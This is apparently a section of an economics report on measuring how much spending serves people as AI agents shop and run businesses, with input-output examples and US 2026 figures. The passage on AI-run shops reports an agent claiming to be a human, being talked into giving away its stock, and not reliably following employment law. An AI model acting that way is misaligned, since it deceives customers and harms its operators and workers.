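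Suppose 1,000 households each want a bag of coffee, half of them mild and half dark, and their agents choose wrongly one time in ten. If the mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, about 100 households get the wrong coffee, but shops still sell about 500 bags of each kind. Now suppose all the agents run on one model that buys dark coffee for one in ten of the households that want mild, and makes no other mistakes. Shops then sell 450 bags of mild and 550 of dark, and roasters overestimate how many people want dark. The human share is the same in both cases, because households pay for all 1,000 bags and drink them.

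The first version meets the conditions that Hadfield and Koh give for prices to keep working. The market must be large enough that no single buyer moves the price, and mistakes must be independent and average out to zero. The second condition looks fragile when millions of people rent copies of a few models. But Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Dai and Koh in which the distortion lowers prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes.

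Project Deal offers some evidence on a related problem, the quality of the agent. In two of the four versions of its market, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee either its strongest model at the time or its smallest. Across all four versions, the stronger model paid $2.45 less for the same item as a buyer and got $2.68 more as a seller, large differences given the median price of $12. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of the two mixed versions and the smaller model in the other, 17 preferred their results with the stronger model and 11 preferred their results with the smaller one, a split that chance could easily produce.

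The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, so the effects may differ in size among ordinary shoppers. The goods were second-hand, and sales between households add nothing to final demand. But if the same gap appeared in shops, people with weak agents would pay more for the same goods, which would raise measured human demand without anyone getting more.

Delegated purchases can stay in the human total despite these problems, since people also make mistakes and respond to advertising when they shop for themselves. But the problems do justify reporting delegated spending on a separate line, split by whether the buyer or the seller supplied the agent.

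### What agents pay for today

Such a line would be hard to fill in now. Gondauri and Batiashvili say in *The Agentic Economy* (2026) that globally comparable data on the tasks people delegate to AI do not yet exist. The best public evidence comes from payment systems built for software. According to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), four major standards appeared within about a year, and one, x402, had reportedly handled over 150 million transactions.

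x402 is the easiest to study because it settles payments on blockchains, which are public ledgers. A program requests some data, the server replies with a price, and the program sends back a signed authorisation to pay. A middleman called a facilitator then carries out the payment, nearly always in a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, and covers the transaction fee. Since the payer owes no fee, anyone can send the same money between their own wallets millions of times at almost no cost.

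Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found that fake trading accounts for most of the traffic. They examined 280 days of x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains that carry them, up to June 2026, covering 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million. The usual signs of fake trading, such as identical amounts at regular intervals, are little help because honest software behaves the same way. The researchers instead traced where each wallet's money came from and checked whether payments ever left a linked group of wallets.

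In one group, a funder spread $10,000 over 337 wallets. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single account, and 98 percent of the money that reached it went back to the funder. Across all of Base, 21 percent of payments were provably fictitious, another 64 percent stayed within a linked group, and only 15 percent went to anyone outside.

The fictitious payments made up more than half of the value, so genuine trade came to at most $20.3 million. Only $187,861 verifiably went from apparently independent payers to a service in the public catalogue. The true amount could be anywhere between these two figures, because some payments within a group may come from real customers whose wallets one company manages.

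Even a genuine payment may not come from an AI agent, since a simple scheduled script leaves the same record. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, tried to separate agent payments from scripted ones for TRM Labs, a firm that analyses blockchain payments. He started with $52.7 million of x402 payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then looked for behaviour typical of agents, such as small payments of varying size. Of the remaining money, 7.5 percent looked agentic under a loose test and 0.6 percent under a strict one.

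That is about $154,000 to $1.9 million over roughly sixteen months. Hodge also gives a figure of $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits only the strict test. He acknowledges that both tests may miss some agents because an agent that keeps paying one service a fixed price looks like a script.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives a third estimate, from research Visa commissioned with the data firm Artemis. It counts $15.0 million in x402 payments across 109.6 million transactions up to April 2026, excluding test traffic and wash trades (payments people make to themselves to inflate activity). That averages about 14 cents per transaction, although Visa describes the average payment as a fraction of a cent. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* reports that x402 volume has fallen about 77 percent from its peak.

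These sums are far too small to show up in a national account. They also leave out most delegated shopping. Visa distinguishes software that pays other software from agents that book flights or manage subscriptions for people, and expects cards to suit the agents. An agent's card payment for a flight looks much like any other online purchase, and statisticians already count it as household consumption. The missing data therefore make it hard to tell how much of that consumption people have delegated, but they do not distort the total.

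By contrast, the consultancy Gartner (2025) predicts that AI agents will act as intermediaries in 90 percent of business-to-business buying by 2028, with over $15 trillion of spending passing through agent exchanges. The x402 data aren't evidence against this, since companies mostly buy from each other through other channels. But the forecast only covers who handles purchases. If a bakery's software takes over its flour orders, the orders count towards the $15 trillion, but the same people still eat the bread. Much of the spending would be intermediate demand anyway.

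Gartner also predicts that 20 percent of monetary transactions will be programmable by 2030, which would let payments carry their own terms and conditions and let agents take part in the economy. In the same announcement, it warns that incompatible systems will prevent agents and machine customers from becoming "true economic actors". Neither prediction covers who benefits from the spending.

### Shops run by AI

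Trials of AI-run shops are also small, but they show more of what happens when an agent makes business decisions. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the first well-documented trial, a Claude agent named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, with Andon Labs as partner. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly by selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

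In the second phase, Claudius had newer models, better tools and a set procedure for checking prices and delivery times, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. It also got an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which cut discounts by about 80 percent but approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have made money despite this executive.

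Claudius was not fully in charge, however. It had to go to a human before paying for anything, and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Staff also had to rescue it from bad decisions, including a contract to fix the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. Its improvement did not last when customers were hostile. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters talked their own version into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt.

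Andon Labs later opened the San Francisco shop run by Luna and the Stockholm café run by Mona. Fortune (2026) describes the premise as having no human decision-makers, although people still do the physical work. But *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026) reports that the company has had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the attendance policy it had written.

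Both businesses are doing poorly financially. After about five months, Luna's shop had taken in roughly $20,000 and spent about as much on AI alone, according to etailment. Just over $60,000 of its $100,000 budget remained. That is hard to reconcile with Entrepreneur's report of a $62,000 loss after four months, unless the budget leaves out some costs, such as the AI bill. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the fees for running Mona match or exceed the takings.

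These losses are weak evidence about what AI-run firms could do. The founders of Andon Labs opened the shop to test AI systems and find their limits, not to make a profit from retail, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). One of them, Lukas Petersson, has said more ruthless models made higher profits in tests.

Under the use test, the shops' sales are ordinary human demand, but the business depends unusually little on them. An ordinary café with ten purchases a day would soon close, but Mona's can stay open as long as Andon Labs thinks the experiment is worth paying for.

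### Whether software can own the money

Andon Market's website calls the shop San Francisco's first "AI-owned boutique" and names Luna as the owner. This is marketing, since an AI agent cannot legally own a shop.

Hadfield and Koh point out that people and firms can own things and make contracts partly because states register them, and that no such system exists for AI agents. They describe two ways to build one. A state could require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or organisation that is responsible for the agent's actions. Holding the owner responsible might be unfair or unworkable when the instruction is as broad as "go make $1 million" and the owner could not have foreseen what the agent would do. A state could instead make agents legal persons, as it does with corporations. An agent could then sue and be sued, but it would need assets in its own name that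 a court could seize.

Until something like this happens, an agent may control the password to a digital wallet but cannot own the money in it. It can be hard to find out who does own it. People can declare in public registries that they own an agent, but Hodge notes that this is voluntary, nobody verifies the claims and most participants don't bother. The money test can therefore have a clear legal answer that no outsider can discover.

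A company with no members might get around software's lack of legal personhood. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American statutes a founder could set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that binds the company to follow a piece of software, and then resign as its only member. The software would own nothing itself but would direct a company that does. Whether this works is doubtful, because such statutes commonly require a company to dissolve if it stays without members for long, and lawyers disagree about whether the operating agreement can override that.

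If it did work, the accounts would treat the resulting entity like any other corporation, but no person would be entitled to its profits. Its investment therefore couldn't be explained as an owner's postponed consumption. Any bread it sold to families would still count as human demand.

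## Choosing a formula for the human share

Even after every purchase has been sorted, the human share depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it. A small invented economy illustrates this. It has a computing sector, a consumer-goods sector that makes things like food and clothes, and no government or foreign trade.

| Seller | To computing firms | To consumer-goods firms | To investment | To households | Total sales |
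|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 40 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 120 |
| Consumer goods | 10 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 80 |

The simplest formula for the human-demand share is the consumption share, which divides household purchases by final demand. Households buy 80 of the 200 in total purchases, or 40 percent. But 70 of the 200 consists of inputs that firms buy and use up, so final demand is 130 and the consumption share is 61.5 percent.

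Households buy 10 of the 120 that the computing sector sells, or 8.3 percent. That share understates how much the sector depends on people, because it also sells 20 to consumer-goods firms, which would need less computing if people stopped shopping.

### Tracing sales to the final buyer

Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, traces these indirect sales. It starts with what each sector uses to make one unit of output. The computing sector uses 40 units of its own output to make 120, so each unit takes 1/3 of a unit of computing. Each unit also takes 10/120, or 1/12, of a unit of consumer goods. A unit of consumer goods takes 20/80, or 1/4, of a unit of computing.

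Households directly buy 10 of computing and 70 of consumer goods. Making these takes 10 × 1/3 + 70 × 1/4 = 20.8 of computing and 10 × 1/12 = 0.8 of consumer goods. Making those inputs takes another 7.2 of computing and 1.7 of consumer goods, and each later round is smaller. Computing across all rounds adds up to 10 + 20.8 + 7.2 + 2.8 + 1.1 + … = 42.6.

Matrix algebra does all the rounds at once. If x is the list of sector outputs, f is the list of final purchases and A is the table of inputs per unit, then

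x = Ax + f, so x = (I − A)⁻¹f

In this equation I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and not investment. The matrix (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse. In the invented economy it looks like this:

| Output required | Per unit of computing sold to final buyers | Per unit of consumer goods sold to final buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.548 | 0.387 |
| Consumer goods | 0.129 | 1.032 |

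Household purchases therefore require 10 × 1.548 + 70 × 0.387 = 42.6 of computing, or 35.5 percent of the sector's output. This traced share is more than four times the 8.3 percent that households buy directly. The other 77.4 of computing ends up in investment. The traced share for consumer goods is 92 percent, because computing firms use some consumer goods to make investment goods.

For the United States, BEA (2018) derives tables of this kind, which give the output that industries generate per dollar of sales to final users. The computing column above adds up to 1.68, but selling one more unit of computing does not raise GDP by 1.68, because the total includes inputs that firms use up. According to a note in BEA's *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. I-O Accounts* (2006), the agency stopped calling these figures multipliers in 2009, partly because they differ from the multipliers economists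 use to judge fiscal stimulus.

Tracing also assumes that a sector uses the same inputs for all its customers. Suppose computing firms use all the inputs they buy to make investment goods, and none to make the computing they sell to households and consumer-goods firms. Households then account for 10 of the sector's output directly and 17.5 through consumer goods, which together make up 22.9 percent of that output instead of 35.5 percent. The table of sales is the same in both cases, so only the firms' own records could show which figure is right.

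For the economy as a whole, tracing gives the same figure as the consumption share. The computing sector's value added, meaning its sales minus its inputs, is 70, and 35.5 percent of that is 24.8. The consumer-goods sector's is 60, and 92 percent of that is 55.2. Together they make 80 out of 130, the same 61.5 percent as before. Tracing is therefore useful for finding which sectors or firms depend on people, but unnecessary for a national total.

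### When machines trade more with each other

Suppose computing firms double their purchases from each other from 40 to 80, perhaps because their agents now rent servers by the minute from whichever firm is cheapest, and nothing else changes. Total purchases rise to 240, and the household share of them falls from 40 to 33 percent. Final demand is still 130, so the consumption share stays at 61.5 percent.

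Households' traced share of computing also stays at 35.5 percent, because the computing that goes into each thing they buy rises along with the sector's output, which reaches 160. But the share they buy directly falls from 8.3 to 6.3 percent.

Mergers have the opposite effect. If all the computing firms combined and stopped billing each other, total purchases would fall to 160 and households would make half of them, even though people would buy and use the same things as before.

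The number or value of machine-to-machine transactions is therefore a poor measure of whom the economy serves. It depends mostly on how firms divide up their work and how often they send invoices. It may still help in measuring how much business AI agents handle.

### How much of investment serves people

The choice that matters most is what to do with the 50 of investment. A general formula is

human share = (C + φI) / Y

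where C is consumption, I is investment, Y is final demand and φ is the part of investment that will eventually serve people. With φ at 0, only the 80 of consumption counts and the share is 61.5 percent. With φ at 0.5, it is 105 out of 130, or 80.8 percent. With φ at 1, it is 100 percent.

The lowest and highest answers differ by 38.5 percentage points, which is investment's share of final demand. The more firms invest, the more the result depends on φ, so people could agree about every purchase in an AI building boom and still disagree widely about the human share.

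Homes and hospitals already meet the use test, so they belong with C here. The dispute is about other investment, such as ovens, power plants and data centres.

### Weitzman's case for counting all of it

The best-known argument for counting investment in full comes from *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy* (Weitzman, 1976). People want machines only for what the machines will let them consume later, so a machine's price should equal what that extra consumption is worth today. Suppose people discount the future at 5 percent a year, and a machine adds 2.5 to consumption every year forever. That stream is worth 2.5/0.05 = 50 today, so the machine should sell for 50, and spending 50 on it is as good as consuming 50 now.

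Mukoyama (2021), in *Weitzman (1976)*, gives a short derivation. Net product at time t is consumption plus the value of net investment, meaning investment beyond what replaces worn-out capital:

Y(t) = C(t) + p(t)I(t)

Here p is the price of investment goods in terms of consumption goods. Mukoyama assumes competitive markets and a representative consumer who maximises the present value of consumption at a discount rate ρ. From this he derives

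dY/dt = ρ(Y − C)

Whatever people do not consume earns a return of ρ and raises future product. Solving the equation forward from t gives

Y(t) = ρ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−ρ(s−t)) C(s) ds

The right-hand side is a weighted average of all future consumption, so this year's net product equals the constant level of consumption that would be worth as much as the consumption path people will actually follow. Investment belongs in the total because it represents future consumption.

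To reach this result, Mukoyama has to assume that the present value of a future year's product shrinks to zero as that year gets more distant. Suppose product starts at 100 and firms reinvest all of it forever. Consumption is then always zero, so the integral is zero too. But product grows at the rate ρ, so discounting at the same rate gives every future year's product a present value of exactly 100, which the assumption rules out.

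In Weitzman's economy that is harmless, since a consumer who cares only about consuming would never choose to invest forever. But the dispute here is over whether such a consumer's preferences determine investment. They do not in the machine-only economies that Tugan-Baranovsky, Korinek, and Ely and Szentes describe. Anyone who relies on Weitzman to set φ at 1 therefore assumes that a machine-only economy cannot arise.

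Economists have also argued about Weitzman's other assumptions. Asheim (2006), in *Can NNP be used for welfare comparisons?*, lists two strong ones: that welfare is a sum of utilities discounted at a constant rate, and that utility equals the value of what people consume. He describes later work that relaxes both under certain conditions. His own version doesn't require the economy to use its resources well.

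But Asheim then has to value each kind of capital by what it adds to welfare, given how the economy actually uses it. That value may differ from what firms pay for the capital. By this measure, a machine that only ever builds more machines is worth nothing, however much it cost. Asheim studies whether welfare is rising and does not discuss the human share, but his method suggests defining φ as the present value of the human consumption that an investment will bring, divided by the investment's cost.

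With that definition, φ could even exceed 1. Weitzman and Löfgren (1997), in *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable*, extended the theory to technology that makes labour more productive over time. Oulton (2002), in *Productivity versus welfare*, gives a formula for steady growth in which net product equals (r − g)/(r − g + λ) times the annual yield on the value of future consumption, where r is the interest rate, g is the growth rate of net product and λ is the part of that growth that comes from better technology alone. If r is 5 percent, g is 2 percent and λ is 1 percent, the fraction is 3/4, so net product understates that yield by a quarter. Optimists about AI could fairly cite this result if people get to consume the gains.

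### Putting a number on φ

The definition of φ includes everything people eventually consume, even if they consume it decades later. Suppose machines last a year and earn exactly the discount rate. Each year people consume 5 percent of what the machines produce, and firms reinvest the rest. After ten years, people have received 40 percent of the present value of the original investment, and after fifty years 92 percent. If they consume only 1 percent a year, they have received 10 percent after ten years and 39 percent after fifty.

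Given infinite time, φ is 1 in both cases, and would be even if people got a thousandth of the output each year. But someone who is 60 today may care more about the ten-year figure. And if the fraction that people consume starts at 10 percent and halves every year, they never receive more than about 19 percent of the value. An estimate of φ therefore needs a stated horizon, such as 20 years, and a stated forecast of how much firms will reinvest.

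One observable check is to compare the income that capital earns with the amount that goes into new investment, as Abel, Mankiw and colleagues did in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency* (1989). If capital always earns more than is invested in it, goods flow from firms to people on balance. If investment always exceeds those earnings, the economy has too much capital, and people could consume more now without anyone consuming less later.

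Value added in the invented economy is 130. If wages are 60, capital earns the other 70. Firms invest 50 and owners consume the remaining 20, so capital is a spout. If wages are 100, capital earns only 30, and workers have to put 20 of their savings into firms to fund the same investment, so capital is a sink, at least for that year. Households consume 80 in both cases, so the consumption share is the same.

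Abel and colleagues found that the United States had consumed a substantial part of the return to capital in every year since 1929, and that other rich countries looked similar. Their test would also give early warning in the example based on Ely and Szentes's model. With 2.25 units of hardware, people still consume three-quarters of the maximum, but the hardware is already a sink. It would earn 1.5 in total if each unit earned what an extra unit adds to output, while replacing it takes 2.25.

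The test has weaknesses that matter for AI. It assumes that capital income doesn't include large monopoly profits, which could make a sink look like a spout. Barbie, Hagedorn and Kaul argue in *Assessing Aggregate Tests of Efficiency for Dynamic Economies* that applying it also requires strong assumptions about the economy's future behaviour, although their own test supports the conclusion that the United States does not have too much capital. The test also covers all capital together, so it could miss a growing group of firms that build only for each other in an economy that is a spout overall. A good result is evidence that past investment served people, but it is much weaker evidence about a data centre that opened this year.

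### Gross or net of depreciation

All the shares so far have been gross, meaning they count investment that only replaces worn-out equipment. Suppose this accounts for 30 of the 50. Net final demand is then 100, and the household share rises from 61.5 to 80 percent.

There are two good arguments for the net version. *Green National Accounts* calls insensitivity to depreciation the main weakness of gross product, since an economy that consumes its whole gross output is running down its capital. Net figures also prevent double counting when φ is above 0. A bakery's oven counts once when the bakery buys it and again in the price of the bread, which helps pay for the oven. Subtracting the oven's wear each year removes the overlap. Weitzman's argument is about net investment for this reason, so it does not justify adding gross investment to the human total every year.

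But the net version has a serious fault for this report's question, because it subtracts machine upkeep from total output, and upkeep may be where people's share goes. In the same example from Ely and Szentes's model, the hardware stock is constant, so net investment is zero and people consume all of net output. Their net share is therefore 100 percent whether they consume 1 or 0.75. When consumption falls to zero, so does net output, and the share is undefined.

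*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) shows a milder version of this in a model where automation makes capital wear out faster. As automation rises from 0 to 0.25, output falls from 1.399 to 1.235 and consumption from 1.246 to 0.916, while replacement investment rises from 0.152 to 0.276. The gross consumption share falls from 89 to 74 percent, but the net share falls only from about 100 to 96 percent, even though people consume about a quarter less. These results depend on one set of assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show that the choice of formula can hide a large fall in consumption.

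The two versions may also move together in practice. Oulton examined the American investment boom of the 1990s, when firms bought more computers and software. Depreciation stayed flat as a share of GDP, even though these assets wear out or go out of date quickly, and net investment grew faster than gross. His preferred net measure grew slightly more slowly than GDP, but both sped up by the same amount after 1995. It is not yet known whether the chips in AI data centres will follow the same pattern.

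Replacement investment can instead be traced through the supply chain. Södersten and Lenzen, in *A supply-use approach to capital endogenisation*, point out that input-output analysis treats capital as outside production, although firms use it to make other things. They focus on pollution, because a footprint that excludes factories and machines omits the emissions from building them. *Endogenizing Capital in the Value Added Analysis of Trade* makes a similar criticism of trade statistics that count capital in final demand, alongside household and government spending.

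Suppose computing firms need 24 of the 30 in replacements, and consumer-goods firms need 6. If these count as inputs, the traced share of computing rises from 35.5 to 62.1 percent, because replacing a consumer-goods firm's worn-out servers now counts as part of producing what it sells to people. This is sensible for replacements. Counting all 50 of investment as inputs would raise the traced share to 100 percent, since households would be the only final buyers left. This would again assume φ = 1, but less visibly, because the assumption would be built into a matrix.

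Whichever version one uses, the share should be calculated from spending in current prices. Korinek argues that people's purchases depend more on human labour than machines' purchases do, so the prices of what machines need would fall faster. If chips halve in price and firms buy twice as many, investment in the invented economy is still 50. But it is 100 when valued at the old prices, and the household share appears to fall to 80 out of 180, or 44 percent.

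### Government spending

The human share also depends on which government spending counts as human demand. Suppose we add a government to the invented economy, and it spends 20 on schools and clinics and 10 on defence, bringing final demand to 160. The human share is 50 percent if only household purchases count, 62.5 percent if schools and clinics count too, and 68.8 percent if defence is also included.

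The use test supports counting schools and clinics and showing defence separately, so 62.5 percent would be the main figure. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a model of how automation affects public budgets, similarly counts public services that households receive in kind as part of what they get to use, and sets the amount equal to public-sector output.

Counting services this way makes the human share depend on public-sector pay. Public services usually have no market price, so statisticians commonly value them by what they cost to provide, and much of that cost is pay. The human share therefore rises when teachers and nurses are paid more, even if they provide no extra lessons or treatment, and falls if AI pushes their wages down, even if every school and clinic does as much as before. A separate count of pupils taught and patients treated would show whether the amount of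 service had changed.

Leaving government out of the numerator has a worse effect. The human share would fall if a country replaced lost wages with free health care, but not if it replaced them with cash benefits that people spent in shops.

### Spending that a person decides or can refuse

All these formulas count what serves people, including things they have no say over. A narrower version counts only the human purchases that a person decides on or could veto. Suppose households consume 80, of which people choose 50 themselves. Agents choose another 18, but a person sees each order and can cancel it. The last 12 is standing orders that nobody reviews and treatment that an insurer approves and pays for. The decision-based share is then 68 out of 130, or 52.3 percent.

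The veto has to give the person real control. Someone who approves 300 requests a week without reading them has very little control, even though they could cancel any of them. Researchers could survey people on how often they cancel an order, or test whether they notice a bad one.

The closest existing measure, from Cynamon and Fazzari's *Household Income, Demand, and Saving*, predates AI shopping. It estimates how much demand households create with cash they control. BEA's consumption figures include a large amount that no household pays, the estimated rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. Cynamon and Fazzari remove this rent and add homeowners' actual spending on upkeep and the construction of new homes for owners, which the official accounts class as investment.

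In 2011, official consumption was $10.7 trillion, while their figure for household demand was 28 percent lower, at $7.7 trillion. They do not think the official figures are wrong, only that those figures measure something different. The rent that homeowners are counted as paying themselves may reflect the benefit of living in a house, but it gives no builder or shop a reason to produce anything.

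The definition can reverse the trend. *The Nonexistent Rise in Household Consumption*, a blog post about Cynamon and Fazzari's work, notes that official consumption rose from around 60 percent of US GDP in the 1950s through the 1970s to nearly 70 percent. On their measure, it fell from 55 percent in 1950 to around 47 percent. In the early decades, most of the gap came from the rent that official statistics count homeowners as paying themselves. Later, a growing part came from medical bills that someone other than the patient pays. Removing public health spending alone cuts the rise in the official share from 9 points to 2.

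The 70 percent figure does not prove that American firms depend on people's choices. The lower figure does not prove that people were worse off either, since patients did receive the care. Cynamon and Fazzari's method also does not capture delegation to AI. If an AI agent buys groceries with a household's cash, the method counts the purchase in full, even if no one could have stopped it.

### Which formula to use

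The best choice for a headline figure is the gross consumption share with φ at 0, in current prices, including homes, hospitals and public services for individuals. It needs no forecast, and it falls when machines take a larger share of output. Because it excludes useful investment, it should appear next to investment's share of final demand, so readers can see how much a different φ could change it. The other formulas are better for narrower questions.

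| Question | Formula | Result in the invented economy | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of this year's production serves people now? | Gross consumption share, φ = 0 | 61.5% | It treats a bakery's new oven like a machine that only builds machines, and it can rise in a slump |
| How much will serve people within a stated period? | (C + φI)/Y, with a range for φ | 80.8% if φ = 0.5 | The forecast behind φ can decide the answer, and gross figures count an oven and its bread twice over time |
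| How much do people consume of what is left after replacing worn-out capital? | Net consumption share | 80% | It can stay near 100% while upkeep takes a growing part of output |
| How much does a sector depend on households? | Traced share | 35.5% of computing | It assumes that the sector uses the same inputs for every customer |
| How much spending could people redirect or refuse? | Decision-based share | 52.3% | It falls when an insurer or government pays for care, and it rises if people get a veto they never use |
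| How much business do firms and machines do with each other? | Household share of all purchases | 40% | It changes when firms merge, split up or trade more often, even if people buy the same things |

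## Calculating the share from published figures

Whoever calculates the share should choose the formula before looking at any data, because changing the formula can move the result more than decades of economic change have. This section uses the gross consumption share in current prices, with φ set to 0, and counts homes, hospitals and public services for individuals as human demand. The next steps are to take the national accounts tables, assign government spending and deal with imports. Input-output tables then show how far a particular sector depends on people, and the last step is to publish the result as a range.

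### The United States in 2026

BEA publishes spending in current dollars in Table 1.1.5 and percentages of GDP in Table 1.1.10. The tables it highlights in its GDP releases mostly give growth after inflation, which doesn't help in calculating a share. BEA (2026) announced that from April 2026 its releases would no longer come with tables, only links to its interactive data. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) warns that each new release replaces the figures there. The old figures move to an archive, so anyone who publishes a share should save the tables and note their date.

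This example uses the second quarter of 2026 because BEA is still revising the third. Consumer spending ran at $21,993 billion a year, according to BEA's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2026). Government purchases were $5,627 billion a year (BEA, *Government Consumption Expenditures and Gross Investment*, 2026), or 17.3 percent of GDP (BEA, *Shares of gross domestic product*, 2026). GDP was therefore about $32.5 trillion, and consumer spending was 67.6 percent of it, give or take 0.2 percentage points for rounding.

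The human share also has to include new homes and non-profit hospitals, which the accounts class as investment. BEA's *Gross private domestic investment* (2026) puts investment by households and non-profit institutions at $1,319 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The figure had risen by less than 2 percent in a year, so using it for mid-2026 introduces little error. The figure leaves out flats that companies build to let, although people live in those too.

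The calculation splits government purchases twice, first into consumption and investment. For the last quarter of 2025, BEA's *Gross domestic investment* (2026) gives $6,628 billion for private and public investment together, and its *Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2026) gives $5,501 billion for the private part. The government therefore invested about $1,128 billion, or 21 percent of the $5,344 billion that BEA then showed for all government purchases. The table applies the same split to the second quarter of 2026.

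| Part of GDP, second quarter of 2026 | Billions of dollars, annual rate | Percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer spending | 21,993 | 67.6 |
| Investment by households and non-profits | about 1,320 | 4.1 |
| Government consumption | about 4,440 | 13.6 |
| Other private investment | about 4,470 | 13.7 |
| Government investment | about 1,190 | 3.7 |
| Net exports | −880 | −2.7 |
| GDP | about 32,520 | 100 |

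The second split separates services for individuals, such as schooling, from the army, the courts and general administration. Medicare and Medicaid need no adjustment, because BEA already counts the treatment they pay for as consumer spending. Pensions and other cash benefits enter the accounts when the recipients spend them. BEA publishes government spending by function once a year, and the split should follow those tables.

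Before any such split, the human share is 71.7 percent if no government consumption counts and 85.3 percent if all of it does. If half is assumed to go on services for individuals, the share is 78.5 percent. The upper figure is currently the least trustworthy because it would count much of the growth in military spending as service to people. *National Memo's Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, a commentary on the latest accounts, reports that this growth is in double digits because of the war with Iran.

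### What to do about imports

Dividing consumer spending by GDP doesn't give its true share of final demand, because consumer spending includes imports such as shoes and phones, while GDP excludes them. Imported machines make the problem worse. Suppose people spend 70 on goods made at home and firms spend 30 on imported chips for data centres. GDP is 70, so consumption is 100 percent of GDP but only 70 percent of final demand.

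The simplest remedy is to report a second share, which is consumer spending divided by everything the country's residents buy (GDP minus net exports). In the second quarter of 2026, American residents bought about $33.4 trillion of final goods and services, and consumer spending was 65.8 percent of that.

Consumer spending's share of GDP can move differently from its share of what Americans buy. Between the second and third quarters, consumer spending rose by $320 billion at an annual rate, while the trade deficit in BEA's *Net Exports of Goods and Services* (2026) widened by $337 billion, to $1,217 billion. National Memo attributes most of the deficit's growth to computer chips. Consumer spending stayed at nearly 68 percent of GDP, but its share of what Americans bought fell by about half a point, to about 65.3 percent. Rounding and later revisions could account for much of that drop, and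 one quarter is weak evidence. Still, a large import bill for AI equipment would lower consumer spending's share of purchases while hardly changing its share of GDP.

A more exact method subtracts imports from each kind of spending. BEA's import tables help with this, but BEA builds them by assuming that imports make up the same share of every buyer's purchases of a product. For example, the share of computers that are imported is assumed to be the same for a data centre as for a school. Exports are also hard to classify, because American accounts don't record whether a foreign family or a foreign factory ends up using them.

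### Sectors, and the range to publish

An analyst can skip the input-output step when calculating a national total. For a single sector, the analyst multiplies BEA's total requirements table by the list of household purchases, as in the invented economy. BEA updates its tables for about 70 industries every year, but its tables for about 400 industries only every five years. Neither set lists AI as a separate industry. The annual tables group data centres with web hosting, search engines and social media, so a share traced for that industry covers all of them together.

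For the second quarter of 2026, a fair published result would be 72 to 85 percent of GDP, depending on which public services count. It should appear alongside the figures for consumer spending alone, which was 67.6 percent of GDP and 65.8 percent of residents' purchases, and for other private investment, which was 13.7 percent of GDP. A higher φ for private investment could add at most 13.7 percentage points to the result.

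### Consumption since 1929

BEA's *Shares of gross domestic product* (2025) gives consumer spending as a percentage of GDP for every year from 1929 to 2024.

| Year | Consumer spending, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1929 | 74.0 |
| 1932 | 81.8 |
| 1944 | 48.4 |
| 1950 | 64.1 |
| 1967 | 58.9 |
| 1980 | 61.3 |
| 1990 | 63.9 |
| 2000 | 66.0 |
| 2011 | 68.6 |
| 2020 | 66.6 |
| 2024 | 67.9 |

The share was highest in the worst of the Depression, when investment had collapsed and families were spending much less than in 1929. It was lowest in 1944, when the government was buying ships and aircraft. It reached its postwar low in 1967 and then rose for more than forty years. Cynamon and Fazzari's narrower measure fell over much of the same period.

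From 2011 to 2024 the share stayed between 66.6 and 68.6 percent, and the figure for mid-2026 is in the middle of that range. By this measure, the AI building boom has not yet displaced American consumers. A fall would be unusual by recent standards only if the share dropped below about 66 percent and stayed there outside a pandemic or a war.

### China and Ireland

Official figures put household consumption in China at around 40 percent of GDP in recent years. It was about 35 percent around 2010, well before AI could have affected it. Chinese households receive a smaller part of national income than American ones, partly because state firms keep much of their profit and banks long paid savers little interest. Households also save around a third of what they receive, and they have reason to, because pensions and health insurance are patchy. The money goes into factories, railways and flats,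 and investment makes up more than 40 percent of GDP.

As the share fell in the 2000s, people's consumption grew quickly, but investment grew faster. Some of that investment was in homes, which count as human under the use test. China's statisticians have also tended to value owner-occupied housing from construction costs, which gives a lower figure than market rents would and makes consumption look smaller.

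Irish GDP distorts the share because multinational companies have moved patents and other intellectual property to Irish subsidiaries for tax reasons. The profits from those assets count as Irish output even when few people in Ireland produce or receive them. Irish GDP was first estimated to have grown by 26 percent in 2015, mostly because of such moves. Household spending is less than a third of GDP but roughly half of modified gross national income, a measure the Irish statistics office publishes to strip out much of the multinationals' effect.

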